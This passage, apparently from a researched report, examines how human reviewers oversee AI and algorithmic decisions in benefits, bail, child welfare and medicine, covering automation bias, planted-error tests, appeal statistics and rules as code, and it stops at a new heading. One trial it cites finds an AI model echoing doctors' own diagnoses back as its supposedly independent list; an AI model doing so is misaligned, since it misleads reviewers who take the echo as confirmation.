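These six or so judges were not more experienced than their colleagues. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and in similar cases, and they used the information it had in much the same way. They seem to differ in how they used details in the defendants' reports that the algorithm ignored, such as a full description of the charges, whether the person was homeless, and a court officer's notes on signs of mental illness. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse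 and money, and the weaker judges to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on facts that predict little, such as an address in another state.

The weaker judges were also more easily swayed by other people's cases. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that they released fewer defendants after hearing the unrelated case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Their release rate fell by up to about 12 percentage points. The better judges showed no such drop.

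These explanations are tentative because so few judges were successful. The outcome measure is also imperfect, since an arrest doesn't prove a crime, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates. The study still shows that a reviewer can have information the system lacks and make the system's decisions worse. To improve them, the reviewer also needs to know which facts bear on the decision.

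The judges' extra information was also limited in kind, since they usually decided from the report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant. A caseworker who phones an applicant to ask why a form was late can learn something more decisive than a judge can from a line in the report about an address.

These studies do not show that hotline workers are better reviewers than judges, because they used different tests. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured whether workers departed from a score more often when it was wrong, whereas Angelova and colleagues measured whether judges' departures led to better outcomes than the algorithm alone. A reviewer can pass the first test and fail the second if she overrides a larger share of the wrong scores than of the right ones, but more right scores in total.

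### Can AI apply an exception?

The tools in these field studies worked from fixed lists of inputs. If a caller mentioned a divorce and the list didn't include it, the tool couldn't take it into account. This limit doesn't apply to all AI, since a language model can read the notes of the call. Eiermann and colleagues ask whether their findings would hold for newer tools that analyse descriptions of the allegations and the family.

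An office can test whether the system lacks only information or also the ability to use it by giving it the same case twice, once as it stands and once with the missing fact added. For the late SNAP documents, the second version would have a hospital letter in the file and the good-cause exception in the rules. If the system refuses the first version but accepts the second, it lacked only information. If it refuses both, it also lacks the ability to apply the exception.

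The chatbot that caseworkers in Los Angeles use gives some idea of how well current systems do once they have the facts. The answers to some of its test questions depended on the client's age or disability. Overall, it did far better than caseworkers working from memory, though only the chatbot could search policy documents. The result suggests that software can apply a rule with exceptions to a person's circumstances, although the chatbot would still be wrong in many cases.

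For the hospital stay, then, a human reviewer's advantage is mainly in finding out about it, and software can do some of that too. It can message every late applicant to ask whether something prevented a reply, which would catch some exceptions that a busy caseworker misses. It would also miss people who don't read the message, as Michigan's online fraud questionnaires did. Others may not realise that the hospital stay matters, or may be too ill or frightened to answer. A caseworker on the phone can ask a follow-up question when someone sounds confused, but only if she has time to call.

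Reading free text also exposes a model to false statements, a problem that fixed inputs partly avoid. An applicant can write that she was in hospital when she wasn't, and a model that accepts every such statement will find as many false exceptions as a caseworker who relies on her own sense of who is telling the truth. Both need a document or some other way to check.

The church hall kitchen is a harder test, because adding facts doesn't produce an answer to check against. A language model could set out the case for one household and the case for three. It could also apply its chosen reading to every similar group, which helps if the reading is sound but spreads the mistake if it isn't, as happened when state systems treated whole families as a unit in Medicaid renewals. The office needs someone with the authority to decide what the rule means and tell every caseworker. That person doesn't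 have to review each family's case. A caseworker who settles the question alone may do more harm than good if a colleague settles it differently.

Giving a system more context also weakens review, because it leaves the caseworker with less information that the system hasn't already used. Grimon and Mills think that keeping the tool's inputs narrow may have helped the Colorado teams, because the workers knew exactly what they had to add. A narrow tool is sensible where the law requires people to decide anyway. Otherwise, an office should also test a tool that is given the allegation, since leaving information out for people to supply makes sense only if people using the narrow tool do better than the fuller tool.

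### The case for individual judgement

Some people would want a human to decide the man's hardship waiver even if AI were just as accurate. They often appeal to individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should consider each case on its own merits and not treat the person merely as a member of a group. The psychologist Gordon Allport made a related objection to statistical prediction in the 1940s. He argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending.

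This is weak as an argument about prediction. If we know nothing else about the young man, 80% is a reasonable estimate, and if we know something else, we should use it. The objection then only asks for more information, which a better system might also use. Human experts rely on groups too. A caseworker who thinks an applicant's story sounds true is comparing him with other applicants she has met.

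The moral argument is stronger when it doesn't depend on accuracy. Even if an official and an AI system would give the same answer to every waiver application, some people would still think something is lost when the system decides. They may say that the man is asking the agency to take his circumstances seriously, and that only a person can do that or answer to him for refusing. "Undue hardship" also has no exact measure. Deciding how much a family should have to give up before the agency forgives a debt is partly a choice about what people owe each other, and one may reasonably want a person to make it. Others will care only that the answer is fair and comes quickly, and evidence about error rates can't settle this disagreement.

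A caseworker who signs a recommended refusal in 40 seconds doesn't satisfy the moral argument, because she hasn't given the man's case individual consideration. She has to know about the rent and the asthma, and give him some chance to explain them. The argument applies to fewer decisions than people sometimes suppose. Reading a birth year from a certificate takes no moral judgement, and an applicant whose year the software has misread mainly needs someone to get it right.

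The main objection to individual judgement is that two men with the same debt and income may get different answers because different officials handled their files. A rule that treats everyone over 60 alike is crude, but it protects people from an official's mood and prejudices. In the bail study, for example, many judges let race or an unrelated crime affect their decisions.

The Colorado trial suggests that a score can limit some of this. Without it, teams investigated Black children with below-average risk scores at a rate about 60 percentage points higher than other children with similar scores. With the score, the rates were similar. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Replacing the teams with the score would have created other disparities, however. The score alone would have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children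 than the workers did, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the tool did not significantly change racial disparities in the decisions they examined.

An agency can keep discretion and limit its drawbacks by asking caseworkers to write down the facts that led them to grant or refuse a waiver, and then comparing their reasons across similar cases. If one caseworker forgives a debt because of a child's asthma and another refuses in the same circumstances, a supervisor can see the conflict and settle it. Over time, some of these reasons may become rules that a system can apply. Others will still depend on details that nobody thought to list, and in those cases the agency has to choose between applying a rule that is sometimes harsh and relying on an official's judgment, which is sometimes unfair.

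## Whether reviewers use the information they have, and how to measure it

A caseworker can have the manual, the birth certificate and time to read both, and still approve a wrong refusal. She sees 1959 on the certificate and "aged 57" on her screen, remembers that the system is usually right, and approves the refusal. This is automation bias, because she had the evidence against the output. Hotline workers in Allegheny County often didn't follow wrong scores, so the bias isn't inevitable, but an office can't assume that reviewers will use the information it gives them.

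### Automation bias and reasonable deference

Approving a wrong output isn't always a sign of bias. Suppose a caseworker who judges from memory is right 75% of the time, the system is right 92% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the system is right about 79% of the time:

(0.92 × 0.25) / (0.92 × 0.25 + 0.08 × 0.75) ≈ 0.79

She is right to follow it, although she will accept some wrong outputs. Now suppose she has the birth certificate and reads such dates correctly 99% of the time. The system is then right in only about 10% of their disagreements, and if she still follows it, that is automation bias. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) uses the term "cognitive deference" for when a doctor gives an AI recommendation more weight than her own assessment. According to the paper, whether this is appropriate depends on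 how good the recommendation is and on the doctor's grounds for accepting it.

An experiment can therefore demonstrate automation bias only if the participants had evidence that should have outweighed the advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the evidence was on the screen. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The review warns against applying these numbers directly to practice, partly because the researchers simulated the AI.

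One explanation is that people have limited attention and focus it where they expect trouble. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) attributes this view to a 2010 paper by Parasuraman and Manzey, who studied automation in aviation, medicine and the military. For example, a radiologist who has seen a system get ten images right in a row has little reason to look closely at the eleventh.

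### Doctors with faulty advice

Training people to be critical of AI doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Its 44 doctors had all taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group chose to consult the AI.

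Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given some faulty ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. These scores cover all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

The trial had no group without AI, however. Doctors given a faulty recommendation received bad advice and also missed out on good advice, so the gap combines both effects. We can't tell from it how many doctors abandoned a diagnosis they would have reached on their own.

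In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) can answer that question because their participants gave their own answers before seeing the AI's. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw the AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

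The published counts make it possible to work out what happened in all 736 decisions.

| Doctor's first answer | AI's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The AI was wrong in 92 cases, and the doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of them, a catch rate of 34%. In 17 of the other 61, the doctor started with the right answer but deferred to the AI. In the remaining 44, the doctor was also wrong at first. Some of those doctors may have been careless, but lack of knowledge probably let through more of the AI's errors than deference did.

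The doctors also ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where the AI was right, mostly because they kept their own first answer. They made 128 errors with the AI's help, while the AI alone would have made 92, so as a check on the AI they did harm. This comparison may be unfair to the doctors, because the questions came from public benchmarks that could have been in the model's training data. The model did much worse on open-ended questions about recently published cases, where a version built on Llama 4 got 62% right, and doctors would have more to add to a system like that.

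When a doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, she gave up her answer in 15 of 23 cases where at least one source seemed to support the AI, and in 2 of 25 where none did. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad sources at random, so the wrong answers that came with convincing sources may also have been the more plausible ones. Still, these doctors had looked at the sources and judged them, which is what an office hopes its reviewers will do with a citation.

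A warning about particular outputs may help. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors again worked through six cases with errors in three of the recommendations. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Each accuracy rating averaged ratings from three language models from different families, so the light gave the doctors new information as well as a reason to pay attention, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

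Other studies found less deference. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists became less accurate with AI in only 0.6% of 5,264 observations, partly because the AI was wrong in only 120 of them. Twelve observations met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. That is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong, and the 10% figure is the relevant one for judging whether pathologists catch the AI's errors.

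### Professionals who knew that the AI was biased

Some reviewers follow an output even though they know what is wrong with it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay. Professionals earned more if the people they chose had done well.

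About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had recommendations from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight the AI gave each characteristic.

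The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, 55% of the time according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues. Their oversight didn't prevent discrimination by the generic AI. Choosing between two applicants at random would match the AI's recommendation about half the time, so the professionals were not approving recommendations blindly. They also departed from the fair AI's recommendations in ways that suited their own preferences. The fair AI reduced bias by gender but not by nationality.

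More information would probably not have changed much here. The weak point among the four conditions for effective oversight was the reviewers' intentions. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. The pay in the experiment also encouraged this, because it rewarded picking the better performer, and the generic models predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones (about 92% against 85%). Participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override. An employer that wants reviewers to give up some predictive accuracy for equal treatment has to tell them so and must not judge them on accuracy alone.

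### Time, targets and blame

A reviewer may also approve an output that she distrusts. Suppose a caseworker is 70% sure that a refusal is wrong. If she overrides it and is mistaken, she has to explain herself to her supervisor, whereas if she wrongly approves it, the record shows that she followed the system. She expects trouble only from overriding, so she approves. A target of 60 files a day can also lead her to approve a wrong refusal, because she never reaches the page that would have raised her doubts. In both cases, her manager sees an approval and can't tell whether automation bias caused it.

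Veeva's registry entry for the Pakistani trial, *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists pressure for efficiency, fatigue and diffusion of responsibility among the likely causes of uncritical acceptance. The trial didn't vary any of these, so its results can't show whether they are causes.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) varied time pressure. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, they moved their estimate across an important 25% threshold to the side the AI's estimate was on. The switch was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38. Time pressure didn't change the rate of wrong switches, about 7% of assessments, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The samples were too small to support more than a description of these results.

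Whether reviewers use information also depends on how much effort it takes to check. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. A caseworker is therefore more likely to check a birth certificate shown beside the recommendation than one they have to request from another department, even if they formally have access to both.

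These causes call for different remedies. An office can lower its targets, put the evidence closer to the output, or ask for written reasons on a random sample of approvals as well as on overrides, so that reviewers can't count on avoiding paperwork by approving. Practice alone may not be enough. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

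### Deciding before seeing the output

A common proposal is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's output. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* summarises an experiment by Xu and colleagues that supports this. Nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care doctors, judged skin conditions with help from an AI that explained its reasoning. The doctors generally stayed accurate when the AI was wrong, but both doctors and laypeople deferred to it more if they saw its suggestion before forming a view.

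Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found that having doctors answer before they see the AI's analysis also has drawbacks. They gave 70 American doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. Doctors who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Doctors who saw the analysis first scored 85%. This three-point difference was not statistically significant, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

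The two results are compatible. Seeing the output first makes people defer to it more, which helps when the output is good. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's output, and the AI alone scored at least as high as the doctors who used it, so deferring usually helped. An office can't use their trial to estimate how many wrong outputs its reviewers would catch if they decided before seeing the output.

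Recording a judgement first also took longer, by an average of 57 seconds per case, or 92 seconds once the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions. Only the second difference was statistically significant. Over 10,000 cases, the added time would be 160 to 260 hours. It would be much greater for asylum claims, because a decision-maker would have to read the whole transcript before seeing the summary, which would then save her little time.

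The trial also found that the AI tended to repeat the doctors' answers when they typed them in first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. A doctor who reads such a list may take it as confirmation. The system should therefore finish its output before it receives the reviewer's judgement, even if she sees that output later.

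None of this helps a reviewer who forms her first judgement from the system's summary, so she needs the original papers at the first step. An office that can't do this for every case could do it for a random one in twenty, which would at least show how often the system's output changes reviewers' minds and in which direction.

### What a low override rate means

Offices often cite their override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, as evidence about their oversight. A low rate may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping, as critics say, or that the system is good, as managers say. The three invented offices below each have 10,000 cases and an override rate of 2%.

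| Office | Errors before review | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent system, informed reviewers | 200 | 170 | 30 | 60 |
| Weaker system, uninformed reviewers | 800 | 16 | 184 | 968 |
| Weaker system, informed but inattentive reviewers | 800 | 190 | 10 | 620 |

The uninformed reviewers override at random, so 92% of their overrides reverse a correct output. The inattentive reviewers are nearly always right when they object, but they open few files. Telling all three offices to override more often would probably do harm in the first two and might do some good in the third.

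A high override rate is equally weak evidence. The bail judges rejected more than half of the algorithm's recommendations to detain and mostly did worse than the algorithm. Reviewers' impressions aren't conclusive either, since the Los Angeles caseworkers could hardly tell a good chatbot from a bad one.

An office needs to measure the catch rate and the false override rate, which requires knowing which outputs were wrong. The most direct method is to have experts decide a random sample of cases again from the full file, but this is expensive when errors are rare. If the system errs in 2% of cases, the experts must decide about 3,000 cases again to find 60 wrong outputs.

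### Planted errors

Planting errors and counting how many the reviewers find takes fewer resources. Airports have done this for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (June 2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing Threat Image Projection, software that inserts pictures of guns and other dangerous items into the X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer notices them.

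In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) examined whether such scores are meaningful. They analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 officers at a European airport had seen over four years. The airport put the images into about 3% of bags, and the officers knew about the programme. The researchers compared the scores with results from covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who found more of the planted images also found more of the real items, so the scores are useful. But officers found planted images more often than real items, perhaps because some of the images looked artificial, so an officer who scores 90% on the software will probably miss more than one real weapon in ten.

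The study also indicates how many planted errors a test needs. About 100 images per officer were enough for a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average score stayed below 90%. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between officers and the rest is chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 where a score has consequences for someone's job, which took 214 images on average. An office that plants 60 errors can learn something about its review process as a whole, but it shouldn't use the results to rank its caseworkers.

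Planting errors also changes the behaviour it measures. People are worse at finding things that seldom occur, and airports use the planted images partly to keep officers alert. If a benefits office plants errors in one file in five for a week, but its real error rate is one in fifty, it will overestimate the share of errors its reviewers normally catch. Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, or at least scattered through several weeks of ordinary work.

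The airport's figures cover only the items that officers found or missed. Buser and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms, because officers send many bags to be searched for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid. This gap would be serious for an office, because a caseworker who rejects every output catches every planted error. The office's test therefore also needs to include outputs it knows are right.

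The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones. An office can take closed cases with well-established answers and alter the recommendations to include the kinds of mistake its system has made, such as misreading a birth year, applying last year's threshold or leaving the second detention out of a summary. Past audits and appeals are a good source, though they contain only the kinds of mistake that somebody noticed. The office also can't use a paper file to test whether a caseworker would discover the hospital stay by telephone. For that, someone has to play the applicant and answer the call, as the airport's testers carried real items through the checkpoint.

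### Keeping planted errors away from real people

Missing a test image of a gun harms nobody, because the gun was never in the bag. When an officer spots one, she has to examine the bag again without it, in case the image hid a real threat. Missing a planted error in a live benefits case is more dangerous, because if the office plants a wrong refusal and the caseworker approves the refusal, a household may go without food.

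The office therefore has a duty to stop every planted error, whatever the reviewer does. Invented applicants and copies of closed cases are the safest to use for the test. The software should mark each planted case in a way reviewers can't see and block it from producing a letter, a payment or an entry in anyone's record. Someone outside the team should check each day that every planted case has been removed. If the office has to use a live case, it should hold the decision until a second person has restored the correct output, and the test must not make the applicant miss a payment date.

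### A worked example

Suppose an office plants 60 errors among several weeks of ordinary files. Its reviewers, using their usual screen, catch 18, or 30%, with a 95% interval of about 20% to 43%. The office then repeats the test with 60 comparable errors, but also gives the reviewers the full file and the relevant manual passage. This time they catch 42, or 70%.

The improvement is 40 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 24 to 56, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The same people caught more than twice as many errors once they had the evidence, which means that missing information was the main obstacle. (The intervals assume that each error is a separate trial. If only six caseworkers took part, or if one type of error made up most of the test, the true uncertainty is greater.)

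If the reviewers had caught only 21 wrong outputs in the second round, or 35%, they would have approved most of the wrong outputs despite having the information they needed. Deference or lack of time would then be a more likely cause than missing information. The office still couldn't rule out some benefit from the information, because the interval for the improvement would run from about −12 to 22 points.

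Two further rounds could show whether reviewers err because they lack time or because they defer to the recommendation. In one, reviewers get the full file and as long as they like. In the other, they get the full file and the usual time but no recommendation. If they decide 45 of the 60 cases correctly without a recommendation and only 21 with a wrong one, they have enough time but are deferring to the recommendation. If they do badly without a recommendation too, but well with unlimited time, the office should change its targets.

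The correct outputs matter as much as the planted errors. Suppose each of the two original rounds also contained 240 correct outputs, and reviewers wrongly changed 6 of them with the usual screen and 12 with the full file. If the system errs in 8% of cases, review with the usual screen would reduce the errors in 10,000 cases from 800 to about 790, and review with the full file to about 700. The full file is better, but by much less than the increase from 30% to 70% in planted errors caught suggests, and the office has to decide whether the improvement justifies the extra reading.

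In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) argues that organisations should use people to oversee AI only where they have proved that this prevents harm in the case at hand. This standard is demanding, but a test of this size would let many offices find out whether they are close to meeting it.

### Reading appeal statistics

Appeals also reveal wrong decisions without offices having to plant test cases, but the figures are easy to misread. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. They require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer's approval before treatment, for many expensive services. KFF, a US health policy organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers refused 4.1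 million requests (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of those refusals, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed decisions.

The four-in-five reversal rate covers only refusals that were appealed, and these were not a random sample, so the share of all refusals that were wrong could be different. A doctor is more likely to appeal when she has a strong case, which would make the reversal rate higher among appeals than it would be among other refusals. But some patients with equally strong cases don't appeal because they are too ill or don't know that they can.

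The known reversals amount to 0.115 × 0.807, or about 9.3% of all refusals. Nobody knows what would have happened to the 88.5% that went unchallenged. Based on the appeal figures alone, the share of refusals that an appeal would reverse could be anywhere from 9.3%, if insurers would have upheld every unchallenged refusal, to 97.8%, if they would have reversed them all.

The share of refusals that were appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, and insurers still reversed more than 80% of the appealed refusals each year. If only the strongest cases had reached appeal in 2019, the additional appeals would probably have been weaker and the reversal rate would have fallen. The consistently high rate suggests that insurers would also have reversed many of the refusals nobody appealed, though the mix of treatments and insurers may have changed over the same years.

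A reversal also doesn't prove that the original reviewer made a mistake with the information she had. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked the necessary documents. If a doctor sends a missing scan with the appeal, the refusal and the later approval can both be correct. The refusal still delayed treatment, and the reviewer may also have failed to ask for a scan she needed. But that is a different failure from refusing when she had the scan, so an insurer has to sort its reversals by cause before it can learn from them. KFF's figures also don't separate refusals that involved AI from those that didn't, so they can't measure how well human reviewers check AI.

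An insurer would have to reopen a random sample of unappealed refusals to estimate the error rate among all refusals. Suppose it reopens 400 and independent doctors find that 60 of them (15%) should have been approvals. If every reversal on appeal also corrected a real error, the overall error rate would be the 9.3% of refusals reversed on appeal plus 15% of the 88.5% that nobody appealed, or about 23%. Wrongful approvals would need a separate sample, because a patient whose insurer approves a treatment by mistake has no reason to appeal.

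## Dividing the work between reviewers and AI

An office may find that its reviewers catch most errors when they have the full file and plenty of time, but that it can't provide both for every case, so it has to decide where to use its reviewers. A common proposal is for AI to handle the large volume of cases and the complicated rules, and for people to make the judgements.

Few cases can be left entirely to AI or to a reviewer, however, so it makes more sense to divide the decision into tasks first. The claim for taxi fares involves a rule with an exception, a birth certificate that someone has to read correctly and, in one version, a hospital stay that someone has to discover. If the office labels the claim "routine" and leaves it to software, nobody phones the applicant, but a caseworker who handles everything may get the rule wrong.

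### The tasks within one decision

Software can do much of the work of collecting documents at little cost per case, by sending requests and reminders and looking for records that other agencies already hold. But it does badly with people who don't respond, and it can attach the wrong person's record to a file. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on benefits systems from the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, points out that recipients are better placed than staff to notice such a mismatch, because they know which records are theirs. So applicants should see what the software has collected, and a person should take over when someone doesn't answer.

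Using AI to extract facts from the documents is riskier, as the faulty asylum summaries showed. It isn't clear, though, that people would do it more accurately. A birth year is much easier to extract than an account of persecution, and a reviewer with the certificate at hand can check it in seconds.

How well AI finds the right rule depends heavily on the documents it can search. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a 2025 report by researchers at Georgetown University, describes four experiments with SNAP and Medicaid rules. In one, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a list of SNAP rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas and asked it to fill in the values. It got none of the income and asset limits right without the state manuals, but got nearly everything right when it could search them. In one of the remaining mistakes, it misstated how long Georgia approves benefits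 before a household must renew. The relevant passage was missing from the documents it searched, and the model supplied a wrong value instead of leaving a blank.

The model was also better at avoiding false statements than at giving the whole rule. The researchers tested it with 19 questions and requests about each of six states' SNAP manuals and scored the answers from 1 to 5. Average accuracy ranged from 83% to 97% of the maximum score, depending on the state, while completeness ranged from 35% to 63%. When asked who qualifies in Georgia, it answered that applicants must be aged 53 to 59, apparently because it had found a passage on a voluntary work programme. The two people who scored the answers weren't experts in the states' policies, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But the Los Angeles experiment showed that relying on human memory isn't safe either.

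Who should look for exceptions depends on whether the relevant fact has been recorded. Software can at least search the file for a hospital letter, but if nobody has recorded the hospital stay, someone has to ask about it.

In many cases, the right facts and the right rule determine the answer, such as whether the medical deduction is $60. Other cases depend on whether someone "needs" a service or "intends" to deceive the agency, and Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban consider AI ill-suited to these. People also have a mixed record on discretionary decisions, as the bail judges showed, so the argument for giving them such cases rests partly on who ought to decide.

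Finally, someone has to explain the decision. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) reports that the SNAP applicants it studied struggled with the bureaucratic language of decision letters and couldn't verify how the agency had calculated their benefits. A language model can put a letter into plain words, but it can also write a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the decision. So it should start from the facts and the rule the office used, and a reviewer should confirm the letter before a refusal goes out.

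Applying the rule to the facts needs a longer discussion, because offices can choose between two quite different kinds of software for it.

### Language models and rules as code

One kind is a language model that reads the rule and the facts and writes an answer. The other is an ordinary program. For the medical deduction, the program would check whether a household member is at least 60 or disabled. If so, it would subtract $35 from the monthly medical costs and deduct the rest. Given an age of 67 and costs of $95, it will return $60 every time until somebody changes the program.

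Governments call the practice of publishing rules in this form "rules as code". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) dates the practice to a 2018 New Zealand programme and mentions later work in Denmark, France and Australia. Most of this work is still being piloted and focuses on rules with definite conditions, such as those for benefits and tax.

The two kinds of software can also work together. A language model can write a program for each case, or people can write and check one program once and use the language model only to turn the facts of each case into inputs for it.

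*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) compared models' direct answers with programs the models wrote to calculate the tax in 100 invented cases. The models had the text of nine sections of the US tax code, and an answer counted as right only if it matched the tax owed to the nearest dollar. If a program failed to run properly within ten seconds, the case went unanswered. In real use, it would go to a person.

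| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Direct answer | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3 | Writes a program | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | Direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | Writes a program | 53 | 13 | 34 |

Both o3 and GPT-5 gave fewer wrong answers when they wrote programs. This was a clear improvement for o3, but the main change for GPT-5 was fewer right answers and more unanswered cases. Of the answers GPT-5 gave, 20% were still wrong, compared with 24% before. Jurayj and colleagues also report that results improved considerably when the models could use a hand-written program of the tax rules and examples of correctly coded cases.

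Exceptions to exceptions can be especially hard for language models. Suppose an office refuses late documents unless the applicant was in hospital, but still refuses them if a relative had authority to act for her. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested rules with this structure, including 68 cases under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 right and wrongly refused the other seven. Simpson and colleagues reran each of those seven cases ten times, and the model never got one right.

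They then told the model to consider each exemption separately. Wrongful refusals fell from seven to four, but the model now made 20 wrongful approvals, and its accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. When they repeated the original test in April, the model made only one mistake. Its name hadn't changed and nobody had announced a new version. An office that had tested its system in March would therefore have had no reason to think the results were out of date, and the next change might not be an improvement.

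Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which makes a competing product in which a program applies the rules. The program's perfect score across the 225 cases of the main test means only that its answers matched its own coded rules. Jurayj and colleagues' test has a similar limit, because its correct answers also came from coded rules and its designers had edited the tax law to remove ambiguities. Neither test can show that a program encodes the law correctly. Language models also did well on some of Simpson and colleagues' rules, with a perfect score on 43 cases about English-language requirements for UK immigration.

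A program's more important advantage is that people can read it. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025), which describes a method for turning legal text into Python code, suggests that compliance officers inspect the code, test it and correct particular entries. An office could run cases for a woman of 59, a woman of 60 and a disabled man of 30, and see at once whether the age rule works. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) found that logic programs were also better than language models at detecting contradictions within tax law, although the language models were useful for drafting the rules in code.

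Those drafts need careful checking. The Georgetown researchers asked GPT-4o to write a program that decides whether someone in Georgia must register for work to receive SNAP. They tried three ways of asking, and the best program was only "partially correct". When they had the model write a summary, then an outline, then the program, the summary omitted the exemption for people aged 51 to 59 who are unfit for work or care for a child under six. The outline then exempted every carer without checking whom they cared for, and the final program didn't run. Newer models probably write better code, but a model can still drop an exception whenever it condenses a rule before coding it.

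Writing rules as code doesn't solve every problem. Even a correct program will refuse the deduction if it receives the wrong birth year. A mistake in the code will be repeated across cases, as happened in the Medicaid renewals, and a person still has to judge what counts as "undue hardship". People can inspect a program only if the agency lets them see it, and according to Digital Government Hub, no US government agency had made its eligibility code open source by March 2025.

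The best way to apply rules with definite conditions is therefore a program that policy experts have checked, with a language model helping to draft it and enter the facts. Reviewers then don't have to work out how the age rule applies to each applicant, and can concentrate on whether the entries are true and complete.

### Choosing which cases go to a person

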